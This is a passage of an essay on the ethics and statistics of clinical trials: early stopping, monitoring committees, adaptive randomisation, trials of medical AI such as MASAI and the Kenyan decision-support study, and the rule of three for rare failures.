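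For the same reason, a committee has to weigh harm against possible benefit. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of atabecestat, a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease, which planned to enrol 1,650 people. It was stopped after 557 had joined, because participants had serious rises in liver enzymes and the possible benefit no longer seemed to justify the danger. A trial of a cancer drug with the same effect on the liver might well have continued. The researchers followed the atabecestat participants for another six months and confirmed that the drug had also made their thinking worse.

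Researchers stop a trial for futility when it is very unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. Statisticians often measure this by conditional power, the chance of a significant final result given the data so far and an assumption about the rest. Suppose that at the third look of the mammogram trial, the radiologists had missed 121 cancers and the software 119. If the software prevents a quarter of missed cancers, as its makers had hoped, the trial would have only about a 7 per cent chance of crossing the final O'Brien-Fleming threshold. If the software makes no difference, the chance is about one in a thousand. A chance below 10 or 20 per cent commonly counts as futile.

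SHINE, a trial of intensive blood-sugar control after a stroke, stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. Good outcomes occurred in 20.5 per cent of the intensive group and 21.6 per cent of the other. SHINE's futility rule became easier to meet as data accumulated. At the first look, only a p-value of at least 0.949, meaning almost identical results, would have stopped the trial, but by the fourth look 0.293 was enough. Ciolino and colleagues recommend treating such rules as advice, because a poor average result can hide a benefit in one group of patients and a harm in another. Futility means that the trial probably can't show a difference between the two options, not that they are equal, so experts may still disagree after it ends.

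### What early stopping does to the answer

In the mammogram example, the service that stopped early reported almost twice the benefit that the longer trial found. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* (Briel, Lane and colleagues, 2009) explains that trials with a stopping rule tend to stop at a "random high". Early results vary widely around the true effect, and researchers stop when the results happen to be high but continue when they are low.

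In a 2010 study known as STOPIT-2, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* (Prutsky, Domecq and colleagues, 2013) reports that the stopped trials overstated the benefit by about a third on average, whether or not they had used a statistical stopping rule. For nearly two thirds of the questions, the other trials taken together did not demonstrate any benefit. Some of those comparisons may have been too small to detect one, but the figure is still a reason to doubt that the stopped trials had settled those questions.

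Nobody knows the true effect of a real drug, so Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with drug effects they set themselves. They modelled the trials on a typical one that had stopped early, with about 500 patients and a single interim analysis. After consulting a panel of doctors and pharmacists, they assumed that half of new drugs have no effect and few have a large one. About 5 per cent of the simulated trials stopped early. In these, the drug appeared to prevent a median of 55 per cent of bad outcomes, while the true median was 39 per cent.

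A stricter threshold reduced the overestimate surprisingly little. The typical overestimate was about 15 percentage points for any threshold between two and three standard errors, and still 11 points at four. The number of events, meaning deaths, strokes or whatever the trial counted, mattered more. Large trials that stopped early overstated the benefit by only about 2 points. Liu and Garrison suggest waiting for at least 250 events to keep the error below 5 points, a figure they chose for drugs that prevent common heart and circulatory problems. A less promising treatment would need more. The mammogram trial had 132 events at its second look.

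Defenders of early stopping can reply that a planned rule is meant to prevent false claims of benefit, not to guarantee an accurate estimate. The simulation suggests that it does prevent them, since fewer than 1 per cent of the simulated trials that stopped early had tested a drug that was really harmful. Many of the worst real cases also involved poor planning. Of 143 stopped trials in an earlier review, 28 had applied no stricter threshold at their interim looks, and another 28 had not described their methods or stated a threshold.

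Ciolino and colleagues offer a Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal for stroke as an example of early stopping done properly. The researchers planned to enroll 690 patients and analyze the results at a quarter, half and three quarters of that number. They stopped at the first analysis, when the odds of a better outcome were 2.24 times as high with clot removal. The ratio was 2.28 when they included everyone who had already enrolled, but this is weak confirmation because nearly four fifths of those patients had been in the first calculation. The first result was about 2.9 standard errors from no effect, which passed the trial's own threshold but was well below the 4.05 that O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires at the first of four analyses.

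A planned stopping rule makes it unlikely that the new treatment is worse on the outcome the trial measured, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain, which matters whenever the decision depends on a trade-off. Some statisticians would correct the estimate by pooling stopped trials with completed ones. Briel and colleagues point out that this works poorly when there is little data from completed trials. In more than a third of the combined analyses that included a stopped trial, the stopped trials carried over 40 per cent of the weight.

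Stopping early also leaves less time for harms to appear. If the mammogram service stops at the second look, it will have tried the software on 40,000 women instead of 100,000 and learned nothing about faults that appear only after a year or two of use. The FDA therefore advises committees to check the evidence on safety, on how long the benefit lasts and on important subgroups before they stop a trial for benefit. Once a trial has been declared a success, it may be hard to get funding or volunteers for another trial.

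Researchers sometimes start or continue a similar trial even though they know an earlier one stopped for benefit. Prutsky and colleagues observe that these researchers implicitly disagree that the question was settled, and set out to count how often this happens. The count is a good test of whether equipoise really ended, because it records what experts were prepared to do. One repeat trial proves little, since its investigators may have had a different kind of patient in mind, but if many repeat trials randomised the same kind of patient as the first trial, its result had not convinced the profession.

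### The people who see the results

In most large trials of serious conditions, a data monitoring committee interprets the interim results. The idea goes back to a 1967 report for the US National Heart Institute, which said that participants needed somebody to watch the data but that the people running a trial could not be fully objective. *Data and Safety Monitoring*, by Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues, gives monitoring three purposes: to protect participants, to protect patients outside the trial who have the same condition, and to make sure that the trial is informative. When one treatment takes an early lead, protecting participants conflicts with making sure that the trial is informative.

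The FDA's 2024 guidance on data monitoring committees is still a draft and will replace the 2006 version once final. US rules require a committee only for emergency research without consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious illness. A committee needs at least one statistician and doctors who know the disease, and may include an ethicist if the trial is risky. Members should have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor (usually the company or agency behind the trial) or its direct competitors. The FDA also says that people with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable.

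Before the committee sees any results, it and the sponsor agree on a written charter that sets out when the committee will meet, what data it will see, what it may recommend and which stopping rules will guide it. The rules do not bind the committee, which may also consider side effects, new results from other trials or doubts about the quality of the data. Once members have seen results by arm, they should not help redesign the trial.

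Only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports see those results. The committee discusses recruitment and missing data with the sponsor in an open session, then compares the arms in private. Pocock argued for some secrecy in 1978, because doctors who see an interesting but inconclusive lead may treat or recruit patients differently. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership founded by the FDA and Duke University, goes further in *Data Monitoring Committees* (2025). It recommends that committees be free to request extra meetings and analyses without telling the sponsor, who might otherwise guess that something had happened.

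The committee is independent, but it only advises the sponsor, who decides whether to stop. If the two cannot agree, CTTI recommends that the sponsor send its decision, its reasons and the committee's written advice to regulators and ethics committees, who may then act on their own. Readers can later check some of this, because in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to explain the interim analyses and stopping guidelines of every published trial and, where relevant, why the trial ended. A company that tests its own AI system has no such committee unless it sets one up.

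Freedman objects that such secrecy keeps investigators ignorant without removing their duty to find out. This seems right when the secrecy is meant to preserve a doctor's personal uncertainty. But clinical equipoise doesn't depend on that uncertainty, so secrecy can be justified more modestly, as a way to keep the comparison fair.

The committee must then recognise when equipoise has ended. This is difficult because it has to judge whether informed experts would still disagree, when other experts have not seen the interim results and those with the strongest views were kept off the committee. The charter would be a natural place to record what result would persuade the sceptics, but most stopping rules specify only an error rate.

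### Changing the odds during a trial

Researchers can change the odds of assignment as results come in, instead of choosing between continuing and stopping. In response-adaptive randomisation, each new patient is more likely to be assigned to whichever arm is doing better so far. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to William Thompson in 1933. Versions of Thompson's method are now very popular in machine learning but remain rare in medicine.

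A trial in the 1980s tested ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, in critically ill newborn babies. The researchers assigned treatments as if drawing balls from an urn. Each survival added a ball for the treatment the baby had received, and each death added one for the other treatment. If the urn starts with one ball for each treatment, a survival on ECMO and a death on the usual treatment leave three balls for ECMO and one for the usual treatment. Eleven babies received ECMO and all lived, while the only baby who received the usual treatment died. Many doctors would not accept a comparison with only one baby on the usual treatment, and a second trial followed with fixed odds of receiving each treatment. The first trial protected its participants well, but it did not meet Freedman's second condition, that a trial should be able to settle the dispute.

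Milder versions have the same drawback to a lesser degree. If outcomes vary about equally in both arms, a trial that assigns patients three to one needs a third more of them than an evenly divided trial for the same precision. An even trial of 1,000 patients gives 500 of them the worse treatment, while a three-to-one trial that favors the better treatment needs 1,333 patients and gives 333 of them the worse one. That is better for the participants, but everyone outside the trial waits longer for the answer.

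Adaptive odds can also make an ineffective system look beneficial when conditions change during the trial. Suppose the software makes no difference, but readers miss 20 per cent of cancers in the first year and 10 per cent in the second because the clinics have bought better scanners. In the first year, 100 women with cancer are split evenly between the arms. In the second, 80 out of 100 are assigned to the software arm because it took an early lead by chance. Overall, the software arm misses 18 of 130 cancers, or 14 per cent, and the other arm misses 12 of 70, or 17 per cent. Researchers can remove this false difference by comparing the arms within each year, but they have to think to do so.

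Critics also say that the method breaches equipoise. They argue that results strong enough to give the next patient a 75 per cent chance of the leading treatment seem strong enough to justify 100 per cent, and that weaker results don't clearly justify changing the odds at all. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* reports the philosopher Nicolas Fillion's reply that a trend can be a good reason to adjust a trial without being a reason to conclude that one treatment is superior. London argues similarly that clinical equipoise holds as long as the wider expert community remains uncertain.

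London's reply works only if those experts would remain uncertain after seeing the interim results. Otherwise, a trial could maintain equipoise indefinitely just by keeping its results secret. If they would remain uncertain, adaptive odds are compatible with Freedman's principle, because a trend can shift the odds well before it would convince a sceptic. But the principle gives no reason to prefer adaptive odds to even odds. The wish to give the next patient the treatment more likely to be better comes from Fried's idea of what a doctor owes each patient, and Fried's rule would not have allowed the trial to continue.

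The bioethicist Søren Holm and colleagues, whose proposal *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* discusses, think that participants should be told about any risk of being assigned to a treatment arm that researchers already suspect is worse. In an adaptive trial, that suspicion is expressed as a number, which the computer uses to set the odds of assignment to each arm. If the odds are now three to one, telling the patient so reveals to both the patient and the doctor which treatment is ahead.

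## What does it take to show that medical AI does better than current care?

A stopping rule sets how much evidence is enough, but researchers must first choose what to measure. Saying that a medical AI system is better than current care can mean that it is more accurate than clinicians on stored cases, that clinicians are more accurate with it than without it, or that patients fare better when their clinic uses it. Developers can quickly test accuracy on archived scans. Researchers may need tens of thousands of people and years of follow-up to find out whether patients fare better, but without that work a health service can't know whether the system is worth having.

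### From accurate readings to healthier patients

Tests on stored cases can make a system look better than it is. In IVF, embryologists choose which of several embryos to transfer to the womb, and several groups have built software to help them. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (Afnan, Rudin and colleagues, 2021) examines two results. One system scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is random guessing, but most of the embryos in its data were so poor that embryologists would have discarded them without its help. The other sorted good embryos from poor ones with 97 per cent accuracy, but its test left out embryos of middling quality. Neither result shows that the software can pick the best of a few promising embryos, which is what a clinic needs.

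An AI system may also improve clinicians' performance on a test without benefiting their patients. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which 68 students diagnosed test cases, with half of the students using a language model. Those with the model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for the others. The effect is large, and random assignment makes it credible, but the students weren't treating anyone, and experienced specialists might have gained much less.

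In a working clinic, an AI system's benefit can disappear because staff don't use it. Penda Health, a chain of 16 clinics in Kenya, gave its clinicians a language model that commented on a patient's notes when they pressed a button. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), this first version was used in only about 60 per cent of visits, so Penda replaced it with one that checks the notes automatically.

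Staff may also follow bad advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the Kenyan clinics and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. In 67 of these, the recommendation appeared in the clinician's final notes. The tool also helped remove a risk from the clinician's own first draft in 118 visits. An accuracy score for the model alone would not measure either effect, because both depend on what clinicians did with the advice.

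In screening, a more sensitive system can harm people by finding disease that would never have troubled them. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues note in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that when American clinics adopted an older kind of detection software for mammograms, radiologists found 34 per cent more in situ cancers, though chance could explain the increase. In situ cancers are abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. The radiologists did not find more invasive cancers, and false alarms rose.

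Finally, a correct diagnosis does little for a patient who can't get treatment. *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* (Youssef, Nichol and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 11 investigators who had worked on trials of AI screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. One pointed out that people who rarely see a doctor are at greater risk of the disease and less likely to be screened, even if their clinic has the software. Another recalled a patient who could not afford $60 a month for eye drops. The investigators thought the usual ethical principles for trials still applied but found some hard to put into practice. Usual care varies so much between clinics that it is an unstable comparator, and some clinics already use a rival AI system. One investigator thought it unethical to assume that a randomised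 trial must cost $40 million, because poorer countries could then never get good evidence.

### What are the experts supposed to be uncertain about?

Afnan and colleagues conclude that nobody could yet say whether embryo-selection software was in equipoise. Experts would first need to know whether embryologists would use it for every choice or only for difficult ones, whether they could overrule it, and which patients it was for. The software might be better than current practice under some of these conditions and worse under others. In the terms used earlier for the mammogram software, embryo selection still had too little evidence.

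McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, including London, generalise this point in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (2023). A drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and in the right patients, so researchers in a trial test the drug together with instructions for using it. McCradden and colleagues propose treating AI the same way, as one part of an "intervention ensemble". Developers should specify the system's purpose, its task, how staff will act on its output, the performance it must reach, how well it works in different groups, the conditions within which it is reliable, and how it will be monitored after release.

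Their main example is IDx-DR, an FDA-approved system that screens for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist. Its makers had to show that it caught at least 75 per cent of cases, while eye doctors in similar studies had caught 33 to 73 per cent. But the approval trial did not measure whether patients saw a specialist sooner or kept their sight, so it supports only a hypothesis that the system benefits patients.

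Under McCradden and colleagues' framework, a developer whose system fails in a trial can't excuse the result by saying that the doctors ignored an excellent model, because patients' care in a clinic also depends on how its doctors use the model. Developers might use this excuse often, since McCradden and colleagues cite a review in which two fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials had failed to beat standard care. But no two clinics have the same staff and routines, so someone applying the framework strictly could demand a new trial in each one. A more workable rule would be to require new evidence only where experts can name a difference that plausibly matters, such as less experienced image readers.

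### MASAI, from safety check to final result

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) resembles the imaginary mammogram trial in the earlier sections. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with a commercial system called Transpara. The software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists always made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests.

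The comparator was demanding, since two readings find more cancers than one. There was also real disagreement to settle, because studies of stored images suggested that the software could spot cancers that radiologists had overlooked, but most women in the software arm would lose their second reader. As in the imaginary trial, the main endpoint was interval cancers, which surface before the next screening or within two years and tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse by more than a set margin, in this case 20 per cent more interval cancers.

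The Swedish ethics authority waived written consent. Invitation letters and text messages told women about the trial, and 172 of the 106,106 who came for screening opted out. Harvard AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* proposes that when an AI trial does not seek individual consent, patients should at least know about the AI, and this trial met that minimum. The small number of opt-outs may mean that women approved, or that many did not read the letter.

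Lång and colleagues ran a safety check after about 80,000 women had joined the trial. They could have halted it if the detection rate in the software arm was 3 or fewer cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000 (244 cancers) in the software arm and 5.1 per 1,000 (203 cancers) in the other arm, so the trial continued.

This lead did not disturb equipoise. It was 1.94 standard errors, calculated as for the imaginary trial. If detection had been the endpoint of a trial with five planned looks, this would have been roughly the fourth look, and neither Pocock's rule nor O'Brien and Fleming's would have stopped the trial. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ (60 against 38), as an expert worried about overdiagnosis would have predicted.

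The check was weak protection for the women. The screening programme normally found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, so software that found only 4, a fifth fewer, would have passed. A halt could also have protected only the last 26,000 women at most, although the clinic monitored its overall recall rate throughout. The principal investigator, Kristina Lång, was also one of the radiologists who read the images, and she knew the first results while women were still joining. The other radiologists did not learn the results until enrolment had ended, which is closer to the secrecy that regulators recommend.

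*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on all the women in the trial. The software arm found 338 cancers and the other arm 262, a 29 per cent increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The software arm had only seven more false alarms (772 against 765), and its radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings.

The lead had grown since the safety check. Subtracting the earlier counts leaves 94 cancers found with the software and 59 without it among roughly the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software and coming to trust it. Chance may have contributed too, but if that explanation is right, the result depended partly on the radiologists' experience with the software, and a clinic that buys it shouldn't expect the same result in its first month.

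Given these figures, an informed radiologist could no longer expect the software arm to find fewer cancers or to subject many more healthy women to further tests, as sceptics had feared. Overdiagnosis was harder to judge. The software arm found no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, and it found more of some aggressive types, including 16 triple-negative cancers against 6 in the other arm. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which looks least aggressive under the microscope, so a sceptic could reasonably wait for the interval cancer results.

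*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the software arm and 1.76 in the other. That was 82 women against 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The software narrowly passed the test because the upper limit, 1.18, is below the margin of 1.20. The data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, so ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result when it says the software reduces later diagnoses by 12 per cent.

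Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 73.8 per cent without the software (262 of 355) and 80.5 per cent with it (338 of 420). This adds less evidence of benefit than it seems to, because a harmless cancer that only the software finds raises sensitivity as much as a dangerous one.

The totals are more informative. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed in the following two years. That leaves 65 extra diagnoses between groups that randomization had made similar. Some of these were presumably cancers found years early, which may have saved lives, while others may never have caused harm. The next screening round should help to distinguish them, because cancers that the software found early should then be missing from its group. In Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected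 more cancers during screening*, Lång likewise calls for studies of future rounds and of cost-effectiveness.

Whether MASAI ended equipoise therefore depends on the decision. A Swedish screening service short of radiologists wants to know whether it can drop most second readings without missing many more cancers, and an expert would now struggle to argue that it can't. But an expert who would accept at most a 10 per cent rise in interval cancers could still be unconvinced, and nobody has shown that women live longer with AI-supported reading. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use it, and an expert panel writes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the trial confirms it has a place in future screening. The evidence is weaker for other countries, because the trial used one make of X-ray machine and one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists.

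### Better notes, same patients

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software highlights part of an image. Much less is known about systems that advise on a whole patient. Only five of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, reported any patient outcomes.

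The Kenyan clinics have since provided one of the best tests of such a system. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to see patients with or without the language model. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. The researchers followed 9,691 patients for 14 days and asked experts to judge whether each treatment had failed.

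Treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of patients with the model and 2.0 per cent without it. These raw rates can be misleading because patients from the 16 clinics were split unevenly between the arms. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the model's arm and 9 per cent in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model. The confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not show that the model helped.

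Reviewers who read 2,000 sets of notes found that officers with the model were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics also found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with a nearly identical tool. In this one set of clinics, then, the tool improved clinicians' recorded decisions without a detectable benefit to patients.

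One possible reason is that most of these patients would have recovered whatever the officer did, so there were few failures left to prevent. Another is that the officers ignored a lot of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, but officers followed only a fifth of them in full. The experts thought the officer's choice to follow the warning or not was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. Under-reliance seems to have been a larger problem here than over-reliance, which was the worry in the earlier review of these clinics.

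Equipoise remained after the trial. Later simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the study. Freedman's condition that a trial should be able to settle the dispute is hard to meet when serious outcomes are so rare. Penda can still reasonably use the model, which costs about four US cents a visit, to get better notes. But a clinic that leaves it switched off isn't denying patients a proven benefit, and the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

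### When a system works for some patients

An average result can also hide a group for whom the system works badly. In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) describe three options for the developer of such a system: hold it back until it works for everyone, release it to everyone because it works for most, or release it only to the groups for whom it works.

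They defend the last option with a tool from the University of Cambridge that predicts how women with breast cancer will do under different treatments. Its developers used data from almost a million women and left men out. Only about 1% of breast cancer patients are men, and their hormones and symptoms differ enough that predictions based on women could lead men to the wrong treatment. Giving the tool to women takes nothing away from men, and delaying it would harm many women without helping any men.

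Their harder case is melanoma, a skin cancer that is roughly thirty times rarer in dark-skinned Americans than in light-skinned ones. In the research behind DermAssist, Google's app for identifying skin conditions, people with the darkest skin type provided only 46 of the 16,530 training samples and 1 of the 4,146 samples used to check the system. Nobody outside Google knows how well the released app works for people with the darkest skin. Vandersluis and Savulescu suppose, for the sake of argument, that the app helps light-skinned people and harms dark-skinned people. They conclude that there is a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned people while the company urgently gathers more data.

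One objection to selective release is that it gives a further advantage to people who already get better care, partly because past injustice kept others out of medical research. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that worse-off patients deserve priority, but not so much that everyone else must forgo a large benefit. They would offer the excluded group easier access to dermatologists and explain plainly why the app is not for them. They concede that selective release could tempt companies to build for the majority and merely promise to include everyone else later, so they want regulators to check the scientific reason for the exclusion and the plan to end it. They are less sure about selective release for common diseases such as diabetes, where a company could collect the missing data if it tried.

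Equipoise supports much of this, since Freedman accepted that evidence could settle a question for one group and leave it open for another. But it also shows a gap in the argument, because Vandersluis and Savulescu assume that the app harms dark-skinned patients when one validation sample provides almost no evidence either way. Having so little evidence is a reason to study the app in those patients, with a dermatologist checking every result, because simply excluding them would leave the question unanswered for longer.

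Selective release also requires a clinic to identify the group in advance. In MASAI, screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers in the software arm and 40 in the other arm. The difference may well be due to chance. If it were real, a clinic could not exclude the women affected, because the type of cancer is unknown until the cancer is found. The service would have to improve the software or keep a second reader for everyone.

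### When the system or its patients change

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1 per cent for the older one. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5 per cent for the newer version and 45.0 per cent for the older one. The update therefore seems better at flagging cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not the ones they missed, which were MASAI's main endpoint.

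Lång and colleagues kept the trial's images so that researchers can run later versions of the AI on them and compare the scores with what happened to each woman. This is much cheaper than a new trial and would expose an update that performed worse. It can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, so it works best for small updates that leave the radiologists' task unchanged.

In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA as part of its application for a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Like a stopping rule, the plan sets the standard before anyone sees the results. Its value depends on the tests. If they use only stored cases, a series of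 small approved changes could make the system very different from the version that helped patients in a trial.

A system can also become less accurate without any update, because the population ages, a disease becomes more common or doctors change how they treat it. This is called drift, and the natural remedy is to retrain the system on recent records. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) explains why retraining can backfire when the system is useful. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 patients with a certain medical history would need emergency hospital care within a year. The system's risk score alerts their doctors, who step in, and only 200 are admitted. If the system is retrained on those records, it will put the risk at 20 per cent instead of 30. Doctors who see the lower score may do less, and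 admissions will rise again.

Chislett and colleagues propose a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors do not see the software's score. These patients' records show what happens without the score, so developers can safely retrain the software on them. The patients can have any treatment that others can, but their doctors lack information that probably helps. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choice, but volunteers differ from other patients, and software trained on them would be less accurate for everyone else. A random sample avoids that bias only if nobody asks for consent. Holding out whole hospitals gives neighbours the same care, but it makes care depend on where people live.

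Chislett and colleagues don't think equipoise can justify a hold-out set. If the score has been shown to help, there is no equipoise, and if it doesn't help, there is no reason to keep it. They look at the size of the possible harm instead. They find a hold-out set easier to defend for SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates the risk of emergency admission over the next year, because doctors have plenty of other information and time to act. They reject it for the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly. Their position is close to Franklin Miller and Brody's view of research, which allows some loss to participants if the risk isn't excessive.

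Their argument against equipoise is incomplete, because drift also weakens the evidence that the score helps. Five years after a successful trial, informed experts might honestly disagree about whether doctors still do better with the old score than without it. A hold-out set started then would be an ordinary trial in equipoise. It would show whether the score was still worth using and supply clean data for the next version. Equipoise cannot justify a permanent hold-out set while the score is known to work. For a sepsis alarm, even a temporary hold-out set may be too dangerous. The alternative is to record every alarm and response and use those records to estimate what would have happened without the alarm, but Chislett and colleagues think that no part of the health care system yet keeps good enough records for that.

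## How much can testing say about rare catastrophic failures?

A trial may end without a disaster because the disaster can't happen, or because too few people took part for it to show up. Suppose the imaginary mammogram trial finished, and the software never attached a result to the wrong woman's record among the 100,000 women in its arm. The screening service wants to know how often that mistake could still happen once it uses the software on two million women a year.

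### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of the mistake for each woman. The chance that n women pass through without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. With 100,000 women and no mistakes, the limit is 3 in 100,000, so the service could still see up to 60 mistakes a year. If the mistake had happened once in the trial, the limit would be about 4.7/n, which allows up to about 95 mistakes a year.

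The 95 per cent confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the test would have produced a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. It isn't the probability that the software is safe, which also depends on what experts had reason to believe before the test.

The calculation assumes that each woman is an independent test. If all 100,000 images came from three scanners, and the mistake depends on how a scanner is set up, the service has in effect run only three tests. The calculation also assumes that test conditions match real use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knows how to use a record from one setting to predict reliability in another. Finally, the calculation assumes that the system stays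 the same. A repair that removes one fault may add another, and the old record puts no limit on how bad the new fault could be.

### Counting miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the same equation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

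Driverless cars will sometimes kill people, and most of their supporters want to show that they are better than human drivers, not merely no worse. Both facts make it much harder to show through testing that the cars are safe enough.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
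| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet that really is 20 per cent safer than human drivers would have an 80 per cent chance of passing the test with the 11 billion miles, and a 50 per cent chance with 5 billion. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect. A 5 per cent reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles, while halving the death rate would take about 1.1 billion by the same formula. The human benchmark also changes over time. In 1994, the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

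Robotaxi fleets now cover these distances much faster than a hundred cars could. But CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* argues that Waymo's 96 million driverless miles were too few to compare its deaths with those caused by human drivers, because human drivers would have caused only about one death over the same distance.

Injuries are common enough to study, but a fall in injuries implies a fall in deaths only if self-driving cars crash in roughly the ways people do. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new cause of serious crashes, and a fleet could have an excellent injury record before its first attack. They conclude that developers cannot simply "drive their way to safety", and recommend pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

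### A vaccine and its successor

Medical researchers have sometimes managed to run trials large enough to look for a rare harm. In 1999, American health authorities withdrew their recommendation of RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The vaccine had caused a bowel obstruction called intussusception in about one in 10,000 infants.

By the rule of three, ruling out a risk of that size would take 30,000 vaccinated infants with no cases of bowel obstruction. But about 50 infants in 100,000 develop the condition each year even without the vaccine, so the makers of the next vaccine, RotaTeq, could not expect zero cases and needed a placebo arm. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial of about 70,000 infants in 11 countries whose primary aim was to look for this harm. The researchers monitored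 safety continuously and had a stopping rule for bowel obstruction. According to *Robustness of the healthcare utilization results*, the data monitoring committee judged that the trial had met its criterion for ending enrolment when the database held 69,274 infants. The risk of obstruction was similar in the two arms, and the vaccine prevented a great deal of illness.

Even this trial was not large for its purpose. Among 35,000 vaccinated infants followed for a year, about 17 would develop an obstruction anyway, and a risk like RotaShield's would add three or four. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. An excess is much easier to see if the extra cases come soon after a dose and researchers know to look then.

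Most developers cannot run a trial on this scale. A later Indian vaccine, ROTAVAC, was tested in about 7,000 infants. There were six obstructions in the vaccine group and two in the placebo group, which was half as large. None of the six occurred within 112 days of a dose, so the vaccine is unlikely to have caused them. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* concludes that trials of this size cannot detect risks as low as those of the vaccines already in use, and that only monitoring after launch can measure such risks. India licensed ROTAVAC in 2014, so regulators do accept some doubt about rare harms, even for a product given to healthy infants when a similar product has already caused such a harm.

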